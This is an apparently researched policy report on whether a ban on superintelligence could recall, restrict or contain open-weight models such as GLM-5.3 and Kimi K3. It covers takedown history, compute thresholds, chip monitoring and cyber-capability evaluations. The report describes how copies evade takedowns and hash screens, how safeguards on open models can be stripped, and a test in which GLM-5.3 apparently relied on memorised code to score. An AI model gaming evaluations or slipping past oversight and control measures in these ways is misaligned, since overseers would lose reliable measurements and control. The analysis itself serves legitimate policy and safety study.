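# Open-weight AI models already in circulation and what a ban on superintelligence can do about them

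## What open-weight models are and what a ban on superintelligence would forbid

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run. Its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and from then on people can copy, alter and use the model without asking. Companies in China, the United States and Europe have published many such models since 2023. The best of them now come close to the strongest closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer's service.

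Some researchers and campaigners have called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks. Such a ban would forbid people from building something that does not yet exist, but its drafters would also have to decide how to treat the open-weight models already on an unknown number of computers.

### How a model comes into being

Today's leading models are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple, connected processing units. A weight is the strength of one connection, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment that draws on experts from more than 30 countries. When a user types a question, software cuts the text into short pieces called tokens and turns each into numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights and passes the results on, and the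 final layer produces a guess at the next token.

A model's weights start out more or less random, and training improves them. In the first and largest training run, called pre-training, the model repeatedly guesses the next token in a vast body of text. An algorithm compares each guess with the real text and shifts the weights slightly in whatever direction would have made the guess better. Bengio and colleagues say pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

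Post-training is all the training that comes after pre-training. It includes fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model on a smaller set of data to change its behaviour or skills, and reinforcement learning, in which an automatic signal rewards good outputs, such as code that passes its tests. Post-training usually takes far less computing than pre-training, but it can change a model a great deal. The Chinese company Z.ai built GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, on the same base as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and states in its model card *GLM-5.3* (2026) that "every gain comes from post-training". On ExploitGym, a set of 869 tasks in exploiting software flaws, the newer model solved 105 within a two-hour limit and the older one solved 29. Z.ai writes that hacking skill "developed faster than we expected".

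Running a finished model is called inference. The model produces a token, the software adds it to the text, and the process repeats, while the weights stay fixed. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so they need more computation for each question. Developers can also add a scaffold to a model without changing the weights. A scaffold is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts.

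People compare training runs, and set legal limits on them, by counting floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A common rule of thumb is about six operations per weight per token in training and two in inference. According to Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5*, the parent of the 5.2 and 5.3 versions, the model has 744 billion weights but uses only 40 billion of them on any one token, and it was pre-trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. Six times 40 billion times 28.5 trillion is roughly 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Producing one token takes about 80 billion operations, so the training run used as much arithmetic as generating some 85 trillion tokens. Someone who downloads the weights does not have to repeat the training and needs only enough computing power to generate tokens.

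### What publishing the weights hands over

GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights. Stored at two bytes each, they take up about 1.5 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. Anyone with a copy can run the model, study it, fine-tune it and pass it on.

The file does not contain the training data, and developers often withhold the training code as well. *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), objects to the looser label "open-source AI" because nobody can rebuild a model from scratch without its code and data. This hardly matters to somebody who wants to repurpose a model, because the weights already contain the results of the expensive part of the work.

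A developer that releases a model's weights gives up control over the copies that others run. It cannot watch what people ask of those copies, cut off a user, or roll out a fix to everybody at once, as a company that runs a closed model can. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai acknowledged when it announced GLM-5.3 that it would not be able to control how people modified or used the weights once they were public.

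The licence is the only remaining control. GLM-5.3's licence allows local use, fine-tuning and commercial use. It requires a security review only for organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model to others as a service, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). A licence works only if users are willing to obey it, and Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Chinese users put Meta's models to military use although the licence expressly prohibited it.

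People also have good reasons to want these models. A hospital can run one without sending patient data to another company, and a small team can adapt one to a language that the big developers neglect. Axios reports that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after guardrails on leading American models blocked its requests. A ban that made every copy illegal would affect users like these first.

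### The main families

Meta began the Llama family in 2023, and it remained the most prominent open-weight family until January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1. This reasoning model performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 on a number of tests, four months after OpenAI had announced o1. Williams (2025), in a guide for the newsletter Understanding AI, credits R1 with setting off a revival of open-weight work among Chinese companies and ranks Qwen, from the e-commerce firm Alibaba, as the leading family as of December 2025. Western companies have also continued to release open-weight models. Mistral in France is known for them, and in August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight models since GPT-2 in 2019.

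The releases of summer 2026 were much larger. On 27 July the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (essentially the same as weights). The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).

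Zhipu, which uses the brand Z.ai abroad (TechNode, *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark*, 2026), announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It held the weights back until 28 August for security testing, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Moonshot has since released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was the largest open model in the world by parameter count as of late November, according to People's Daily (*China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem*, 2026). If a statute listed models by name, the list would be out of date within a few months.

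### What the proposed bans forbid

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents, with commentary, a full treaty text written by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other states could join, and would oversee a technical body that runs inspections. Members would prohibit training runs above a set amount of computation, 10²⁴ FLOP in the draft, and allow medium-sized runs only with inspectors' approval. To let others verify this, each member would move all but small clusters of AI chips into declared facilities, where inspectors could monitor their use, and the coalition would track new chips as they left the factory. Members would also restrict research into more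 efficient training, because better algorithms would let smaller runs reach the same result. The draft provides for sanctions against anyone who persisted and, as a last resort, narrow cyber or military action. People could keep using existing models.

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which no inspector can test for in advance. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit training by the capabilities of the resulting model, but nobody can confidently predict those before the run. They therefore use computation as a stand-in, and add a legal presumption that any unauthorised development beyond the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. In practice, the treaty would mostly forbid certain kinds of computation and research. Its definition of training covers fine-tuning and anything else that optimises a model's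 weights, but not writing better prompts.

Other proposals are less detailed but have the same target. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026), head of the campaign group ControlAI, calls for the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and negotiate an international ban. Miotti thinks states could enforce it because a handful of companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them, and large data centres are easy to see from space.

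### The difficulty, and three claims about it

All these controls work on things that are big, scarce or slow to build, but a finished set of weights is a file. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft concedes that software is "considerably harder to monitor and regulate than nukes", which is why the draft targets hardware. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed the 10²⁴ limit by mid-2025, and the developers of many had published the weights. The rough figure for GLM-5 above is about seven times that limit. Xinhua puts worldwide downloads of Chinese open-weight language models at more than 10 billion. This is a poor guide to how many people hold a copy, because automated systems download the same files repeatedly, and there is no register of who holds copies.

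A ban would restrict future training, but unknown people already hold capable models. How much this matters depends on whether any existing model can do catastrophic harm merely by running. Scher and colleagues, whose draft concentrates on training, write that governments would then have to control inference too. They judged that the models of mid-2025 could not do such harm, but Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came later and need a new assessment.

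People who think a ban comes too late often say only that the models are "out there," a phrase that covers three different claims.

Bengio and colleagues hold that once a model's weights are released, nobody can remove every usable copy. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but a determined person can still find a copy that somebody has stored or uploaded elsewhere. GLM-5 already has at least one duplicate, which a Hugging Face user uploaded under the name X-5.

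Whether a government can stop people from using the weights is a separate question from whether it can find every copy. Weights do nothing until someone loads them onto chips, and the largest models need a lot of chips. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. A government that could not find a single copy of K3 might still find the machines able to serve it to thousands of people. Small models that run on a laptop would be harder to find this way. Scher and colleagues, however, do not think it is feasible to keep people from using released models.

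They think large modifications can feasibly be prevented, so they reject the remaining claim, that nobody can keep released models from becoming more capable. GLM-5.3 illustrates what is at stake, since all of its improvement over GLM-5.2 came from further training on an unchanged base. But Z.ai did that training with a company's chips and engineers, and monitoring of large clusters under a treaty might have detected it. A better scaffold requires no training run. The claim could therefore be false for heavy retraining but true for methods that need less compute.

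Each claim needs its own test, because one can be true while another is false. Even if governments cannot recall the copies, they may still be able to control their use. And even if people could use a model freely, a ban on superintelligence would still serve most of its purpose, provided the model never improved and was not already too dangerous to run. The case against a ban depends most on the claim about growth, for which opponents of a ban usually offer the least evidence. Recall comes first, because governments that could withdraw the copies would have far less need to control use or growth.

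## Finding the copies and testing whether a release can be withdrawn

To withdraw released models, a government would have to know which models it meant and who had them. Researchers can use what developers publish to estimate how many models exist, but they know much less about how many copies there are, and very little about modified copies inside commercial products.

### Counting the models

Most proposals for a ban set their threshold by training computation, so an inventory would probably start there too. Scher and colleagues' estimate of 50 to 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025 includes closed models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, has identified 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP up to about the same date, and another 22 that it could not rule out. At least four of the 33 are open-weight: Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, Mistral Large 2 and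 Grok-2, whose weights Elon Musk's company xAI published in August 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports at least 324 models at the lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP by May 2025. Only 156 of those were notable by the institute's criteria, such as record test results or heavy use.

These counts are about a year and a half old, but they allow a rough update. Epoch AI found that the largest training runs were growing 4.6-fold a year, or about elevenfold between May 2025 and December 2026. If smaller runs grew at the same rate, roughly 300 models have now passed 10²⁴ FLOP, because that threshold is now about where 10²³ FLOP was in May 2025 relative to the largest runs. Smaller runs may well have grown more slowly, but even 150 models would be well above the top of Scher and colleagues' range. The count should keep growing unless someone stops it. *Trends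 in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028.

Estimates for single models are also imprecise. Epoch AI grades the entries in its database by confidence, and a figure for training computation may be wrong by a factor of three if it is graded "confident", ten if "likely" and thirty if "speculative". When a developer discloses too little, Epoch estimates the computation from test scores. On models whose computation it knew, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, whose true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it gave 1.5 × 10²⁵, which would wrongly place the model above the 10²⁵ line. A company could reasonably contest a legal listing based on such an estimate.

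The count also depends on what qualifies as a separate model. Epoch AI treats DeepSeek's R1 and V3 as one, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, and it does not count the many variants of Llama 3.1-405B. That rule is sensible for counting big training runs, but in a statute it would produce one entry where users hold thousands of different files. Scher and colleagues' draft has a stricter limit for further training of old models than for training new ones, so inspectors would sometimes have to decide whether a set of weights descends from a model that predates the agreement. Because a list of derivatives would never be complete, a drafter would do better to list the base models, keep a dated reference copy of each and extend the listing to whatever people derive from them.

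### Downloads and derivatives

The download counter on Hugging Face is the nearest substitute for a register of who holds copies. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of the site's data, attributed 2.7 billion downloads to Chinese developers and 1.7 billion to American ones, according to The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*. It counted individual users separately, and their uploads drew 850.8 million downloads, or about one in seven. Those uploads would stay on the site if a developer deleted its own page.

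Figures for the three best-known model families come from different sources and dates, so they can't be used to rank the families. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in March 2025 that Llama had passed a billion downloads, and the company had counted more than 85,000 Llama derivatives on Hugging Face a few months earlier. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Qwen has since passed 100,000 derivatives. *Two Loops* (USCC, 2026), a paper from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes Qwen as the largest model ecosystem on Hugging Face.

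DeepSeek's R1 shows how quickly copies can spread. About a week after its release in January 2025, users had uploaded more than 500 derivatives. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said at the time that people had downloaded the derivatives 2.5 million times, five times as often as the official weights. If DeepSeek had deleted its page that week, it would have removed the source of about one in six downloads.

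Some derivatives are the same model in a smaller file, with fewer bits for each weight, and others result from months of retraining. A ban might well treat the two differently, but somebody trying to withdraw a model would have to find both.

### Models inside other products

Hugging Face can count downloads but can't see what people do with the files afterwards. The best recent evidence of that use comes from a joint investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published in November 2026. Chinese developers accounted for 41 percent of downloads on the leading repository over the previous year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

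The committees obtained documents and briefings from three companies. Airbnb, the rental platform, runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises some 250,000 support cases and calls. Neither Airbnb nor the delivery company DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one. Spending figures are therefore a poor guide to how widely companies use the models, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Investigators can trace foreign routers through invoices and customs records, which free downloads do not generate.

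DoorDash told the committees that it had deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it had spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs, a list that left out smaller uses. The third company, Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot AI and sold it under its own name. The public learned of this only after an independent developer recognised the underlying model. The committees' chairmen write in their foreword that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products".

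Technical tracing helps only a little. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods: a developer can build a watermark into the text a model generates, or a fingerprint into the model itself so that investigators can link a derivative to its source. Both are harder to maintain once outsiders can alter the weights. An investigator who had the weights of both the original model and the suspected derivative could compare them directly, since light fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly. But the weights of a product like Composer 2 are on its owner's servers, so the investigator would need a court order or the owner's help.

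Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen warned that removing Chinese models later would take years and cost taxpayers billions. They compared this to telecommunications, where Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. But DoorDash, one of their case studies, estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, and said it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. The three companies that answered the congressional inquiry are not a representative sample, and the chairmen call them illustrative. Still, the case studies suggest that a law-abiding company could stop using a listed model within months, if it knew it had one.

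Other holders would not answer a letter from Congress. The committees also looked at Chinese military procurement records, and IANS mentions one project whose planners wanted models from four Chinese companies on an isolated network. No foreign government could expect to count or delete those copies.

### How quickly a copy spreads

Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion weights, on 13 June 2026 (Sivesind 2026, in *Alert*). Stored at one byte (8 bits) per weight, the model takes up 744 gigabytes. It fits on an ordinary one-terabyte drive, and shops sell memory cards of the same capacity that are smaller than a postage stamp. A connection of one gigabit per second can transfer it in 744 × 8 = 5,952 seconds, or about an hour and 39 minutes.

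| Model and bits per weight | Size | Time at 1 Gbit/s | Time at 100 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, 16 bits | 1,488 GB | 3 h 18 min | 33 h |
| GLM-5.2, 8 bits | 744 GB | 1 h 39 min | 16.5 h |
| GLM-5.2, 4 bits | 372 GB | 50 min | 8.3 h |
| Kimi K3, 4 bits | 1,400 GB | 3 h 7 min | 31 h |

Real files are slightly larger because they also hold some auxiliary numbers, but someone with a fast connection could still copy the largest model in the table overnight. Suppose one person has GLM-5.2 at 8 bits, and everyone who has it sends it to one new person every hour and 39 minutes. After ten rounds, or sixteen and a half hours, 1,024 people have it.

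The odds are much worse for deleting every copy. If *N* people hold a copy and each deletes it with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that no copy survives is *p* to the power *N*. With 1,000 holders who each comply with 99 percent probability, about ten copies remain on average, and the chance that none survives is roughly 1 in 23,000. With 20 such holders, the chance is 82 percent. Real holders are not independent, and those who refuse are likely to include the ones a government worries about most. But the formula shows that the chance of deleting every copy depends heavily on the number of holders, and therefore on how soon a withdrawal begins.

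### The means of withdrawal

The simplest step is to delete the official page. A developer can do this in a minute, and it stops people who follow old links and software that fetches the model by name. It doesn't remove copies that people have already made, or duplicates such as the X-5 upload of GLM-5. It also requires a willing developer or host, and a developer in another country may not want to help.

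Takedown notices reach further, because a rights holder can send them to any site that carries a copy. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a host keeps its protection from liability if it promptly removes the material after such a notice. But the notice has to allege infringement. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and redistribute it, so a copyright notice against a mirror of the model would have no basis. Lawyers also disagree about whether copyright covers weights, since an automatic process produces them. A government does not own the rights, so it could not send copyright notices itself and would need a different law.

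The MIT licence has no termination clause, and a user who had relied on it would have a strong argument that the developer could not revoke it. Meta's Llama licences allow Meta to end the agreement with a user who breaks its terms, and that user must then delete the model. Termination would matter to a company like Airbnb, which has lawyers and a reputation to protect, but Meta cannot check whether an anonymous user has complied, or even learn that the user exists.

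Governments could also pressure the hosts. A handful of sites carry most of the traffic, and each could remove every duplicate it knew of and screen new uploads. The usual method is to compare hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. Any change to the file produces a new hash, so a user who stored the weights with fewer bits would get past the screen even without meaning to. Hosts are also subject to different countries' laws. Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, but Alibaba runs a similar site, ModelScope, under Chinese law. Cheung and Wang write that even the US government currently has no legal tool for controlling model weights. A torrent, in which users send pieces of a file directly to one another, may have no host to pressure.

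The remaining option is to block downloads by ordering internet providers to cut off certain addresses. Hugging Face has been unreachable from mainland China without special software since 2023, but developers there still use its models through mirror sites. This is weak evidence about how a determined ban would work, because the Chinese authorities have tolerated the mirrors and encourage open-weight development. Blocking the mirrors too would reduce traffic further, but people could still share models over private encrypted connections or on drives carried by hand.

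None of these measures deletes a file from the drive of an owner who wants to keep it. The developer of a closed model, by contrast, can cut off access for everyone. Sivesind reports that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every user worldwide, and that the company complied within hours. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 the next day.

### What happened when people tried

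Z.ai has also endorsed the view of Bengio and colleagues that a release is irreversible. Its staff wrote the risk framework mentioned above with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. In it, Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back. Several companies have tried to withdraw a model, and the results support this view, with some qualifications.

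On 24 February 2023 Meta announced the first LLaMA model and offered the weights only to researchers who applied for them. A week later somebody posted a torrent of the weights on the forum 4chan. The model came in four sizes, which together had about 117 billion weights and took up some 235 GB at two bytes per weight. Meta sent takedown notices, and in March the code-sharing site GitHub removed a tool that fetched the files, but the torrent kept circulating. By then the programmer Georgi Gerganov had already published llama.cpp, software that ran LLaMA on a laptop. In July Meta released Llama 2 to the public under a licence that allowed most commercial use, which left little reason to chase the older copies.

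The notices and the licence did have some effect on businesses. LLaMA's licence forbade commercial use, so in April 2023 a group led by the company Together began RedPajama, a project to reproduce the model from scratch without that restriction. The group thought a lawful alternative was worth the expense even though the leaked files were easy to download.

Microsoft tried to withdraw a model sooner after its release. On 15 April 2024 a team of its researchers published WizardLM-2, and within about a day they took it down, saying they had missed a toxicity test that the company requires. Users who had already saved the weights uploaded them to Hugging Face again, which the original licence permitted, and hosting companies went on to sell access to the largest version. Microsoft never restored the official release. The team had also announced a 70-billion-parameter version but had not yet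 uploaded its weights, and that version never appeared.

Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates images from text, has stayed available through two attempts to withdraw it. The New York company Runway published the weights in October 2022. Stability AI, which had supplied much of the computing power for the model, asked Hugging Face to remove them as a leak of its intellectual property, but soon dropped the request. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found images of child sexual abuse in the public dataset used to train the model, and recommended that sites stop distributing versions that lacked safeguards. Runway deleted its page in late August 2024 without giving a public reason. Programs that downloaded the model from Runway's address stopped working, but users then put up a copy under almost the same name, and a programmer could fix an affected program by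 changing one line.

In each of these cases a company acted alone and gave up fairly soon, so they show little about what a persistent, well-funded campaign could do. The film industry ran such a campaign against DeCSS, a program that appeared online in October 1999 and removed the encryption from DVDs. Eight studios sued the hacker magazine *2600* in New York, and in August 2000 a federal judge, Lewis Kaplan, ordered it to stop posting the program and linking to sites that had it. Opponents printed the code on T-shirts and turned it into poems. Norwegian courts acquitted one of the program's authors, Jon Lech Johansen, in 2003, and people can still download it today.

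The defendants had argued that an order would be futile because copies were everywhere. Kaplan answered that refusing one for this reason would encourage people to escape the law by making sure that others broke it too. The studios later used the same statute against companies. 321 Studios, which sold software for copying DVDs, closed in 2004, and in 2009 a court blocked a similar product from RealNetworks. Copying a DVD remained easy for anyone who looked for the software, but large companies did not build copying into their products.

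Withdrawing an AI model would be easier than suppressing DeCSS in some ways and harder in others. DeCSS was some tens of kilobytes, roughly ten million times smaller than GLM-5.2, and any home computer could run it. But the studios had a copyright statute, courts in many countries and a single well-defined program to pursue, whereas anyone who can fine-tune a model can produce a new version that no list describes.

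### What takedowns still achieve

Takedowns still have some use because most users take whatever the main site offers. Osborne, Ding and Kirk, who studied activity on Hugging Face in 2024, found that more than 70 percent of the models there had no downloads and that 1 percent accounted for 99 percent of downloads. An authority that got a few thousand pages removed could therefore interrupt most ordinary downloads. People who still wanted a model would have to find a torrent, trust a stranger's file and do without updates. Some would give up, although those with a serious purpose probably would not.

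Copies also disappear without any campaign to remove them. A torrent becomes unavailable when the last person with a complete copy stops sharing it. People delete old models to make room for better ones, and an obscure derivative that was uploaded only once can vanish when its author closes an account. The thousands of variants that nobody uses may already be almost out of circulation.

A ban would slow this natural decay, however. People discard old models now because stronger ones keep arriving. If a treaty stopped that, the last models released before the ban would remain the best available, and people would have good reason to keep them. Negotiations would also take months in public view, giving anyone who expected a ban plenty of time to buy drives and store copies. Drafters should assume that the number of stored copies will rise before the law takes effect.

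Model size is a better reason for optimism. Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open-weight models mainly add to what well-resourced actors can do, because serving or fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise. A senior engineer at Zhipu likewise told Cheung and Wang in July 2026 that publishing the weights of China's most advanced models changes little, since most people lack the computing power to deploy them on a scale that would threaten China's security. The basic observation is sound, although Zhipu has an obvious interest in its being true and the engineer was talking only about danger to China.

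But that applies to people who can run the model, and many more can store it. A 744 GB file costs almost nothing to keep, and it doesn't degrade while its owner waits for cheaper chips. Tse and colleagues also describe how a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and release the result, so that people with few resources only have to download it. Fewer people can use large models, but there may still be many copies.

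### What a drafter can take from this

The claim that nobody can recall widely downloaded models such as GLM-5.2, R1 and the main Qwen releases is well founded. Developers have tried to withdraw models within a day of publishing them and failed. Both governments that would have to lead a treaty have heard about this problem from people in their own countries. In China, according to Cheung and Wang, a scholar raised it at a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court in May 2026. A treaty that required states to collect every copy before it took effect would never take effect, and a law against mere possession would criminalize an unknown number of people whom the police could not find.

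The claim that released weights are beyond control is much weaker for a model that a few dozen approved organisations hold under contract, or for one whose developer has announced it but not yet uploaded the weights. A drafter should therefore avoid applying that claim to all existing weights. The law could require official pages and large hosts to stop distributing a listed model, and companies to disclose which base models their products use, but the drafter should not present these measures as a recall.

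A government cannot tell from the survival of copies how many people can make serious use of them, whether anyone can make them much stronger, or how much harm they could do as they are.

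## Measuring what the released models can do

Evaluators usually rate an open-weight model by its capability lag, which is the number of months between the release of a closed model and the release of the first open-weight model that matches it on a given test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, gave a set of hacking tasks to GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, so its lag on those tasks was four months.

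Anyone drafting a ban needs to know how capable the open-weight models are, as well as how far they lag behind closed ones. If a treaty stopped all new training tomorrow, what people could do with GLM-5.3 would matter far more than how long Z.ai had taken to catch up. The lag is more useful for planning. If it is six months and negotiations take six months, the open-weight models available at signing will be about as good as the closed models on sale when the talks began.

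### Turning scores into months

One set of tasks can give an odd result, so the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, combines several. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the staff use item response theory, a statistical method familiar from school examinations. From the record of which models solved which tasks, they estimate an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task. On their scale, 400 extra points of ability multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. In the simplest version of the method,

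odds of success = 10^((ability − difficulty) / 400).

A model solves a task half the time when its ability score equals the task's difficulty, and 91 percent of the time when its score is 400 points higher. CAISI then plots ability against release date and compares the open model with the trend line for the leading American models.

By this measure, GLM-5.2 was level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of six months. On cyber tasks alone it was level with Opus 4.6, as in the British tests, a lag of four months. The spread is wider for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI (2026) put about eight months behind overall and AISI put five months behind on its own hacking tasks. Both figures may well be right, because they measure different things. Anyone who cites a lag in an argument about a ban should therefore name the test it comes from.

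Other researchers measure ability by how long a task would take a person. *Import AI 452*, an issue of Jack Clark's newsletter, describes a study of 291 hacking tasks, with time estimates from ten security professionals. By that measure, GLM-5, the parent model of GLM-5.2, was 5.7 months behind the best closed models.

Comparing release dates understates how far open-weight models lag behind the best models companies have. A company may use a model internally for months before selling it, and Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skill, only to selected defenders. For someone with bad intentions, however, the gap is smaller than it looks. CAISI switched off the American models' outer safety filters to find out the most they could do, but ordinary customers get those models with the filters on.

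### How a test can mislead

In October 2026 Japan's AI Safety Institute nearly reached the wrong conclusion about GLM-5.3 when using ExploitBench, a public test of how well a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, or exploit. The test has 41 flaws from V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and writes code to attack it, which a grading tool then runs. A model earns all 16 points on a task if its code can make V8 run whatever the attacker chooses.

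GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points on the first try, far below the 2.80 that its predecessor, GLM-5.2, scored. Staff at IPA's AI safety institute read the logs and found that the model had never called the grading tool in 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings that controlled whether the model reasoned before acting and whether it could see its earlier reasoning. GLM-5.3 then averaged 8.34 and GLM-5.2 averaged 3.37, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 5.22. GLM-5.3's score rose almost fourteenfold with no change to its weights, but the institute could not tell how much each setting had contributed.

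Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation. Weak elicitation matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones, because anyone with the weights can keep trying new prompts, tools and scaffolds for years after the evaluation ends. The Japanese institute warns that a failure under one set of conditions does not prove a model incapable. AISI thinks its set-up slightly underestimated the open models. As a precaution, CAISI reproduces some of the developer's published scores before trusting its own. It also found that GLM-5.2 did 5 to 10 percent worse in mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

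Scores also vary when nobody has made an obvious mistake. In tests in Japan, GLM-5.2 got 17.5 percent and then 21.0 percent of the available points on ExploitBench. CAISI recorded 21.4 percent in one report and 24 percent in another. A rule that depended on a difference of three or four percentage points would invite many appeals.

Public tests can also overstate a model's ability, because the questions or their answers may be in its training data. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on PortBench, a private test in which the model rewrites a program in another programming language. It scored 41.7 percent, against 60.7 for Opus 4.8 and 80.1 for Mythos Preview. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, all three models scored between 90 and 93 percent, so that test is now too easy to separate them. Z.ai had rated GLM-5.2's coding between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on CAISI's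 private test it scored well below even the older Opus 4.6.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, examined the role of memory more directly by planting flaws in open-source programs and asking GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in about 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular reviewed, the model had drawn on a version of the code it remembered from training. The remembered code sometimes gave the model an early clue and sometimes only confirmed what it had already found. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so memory does not by itself bias the comparison between open and closed models. But it does make a good score on familiar code weaker evidence of how well a model would do on code it has never seen.

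### Hacking

Evaluators have measured hacking skill more thoroughly than anything else relevant to a ban. AISI's test had 70 short tasks, including 18 that a technically minded beginner could do and eight that required ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 at every level of difficulty.

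AISI also ran the models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An attacker has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was a little under seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight, because it has few such networks and because a model may get stuck through poor long-term planning even if it could carry out the next step.

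Together the two tests give the lag of 4 to 7 months that AISI published in July 2026, down from the 6 to 10 months it had found in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. But AISI warned that the new figure might not last. In April 2026 Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking skill it had seen, and no open-weight model had yet matched them.

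Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 on two cyber tests but trailed the most capable models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. K3 never achieved the top result, full control over what the engine runs, while the most capable closed models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

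A one-in-ten success rate can still be useful to attackers because they can try again. If each attempt succeeded independently with a probability of 10 percent, ten attempts would produce at least one success 65 percent of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A real company could notice the failed attempts, whereas the simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Its designers also deliberately built a way through it.

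GLM-5.3 came out in August and closed much of the remaining gap. In the Japanese tests, it gained full control on seven of the 41 flaws with one attempt at each. On 17 September, CAISI assessed it as the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and about four months behind the leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That estimate matches the time between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April and GLM-5.3's release.

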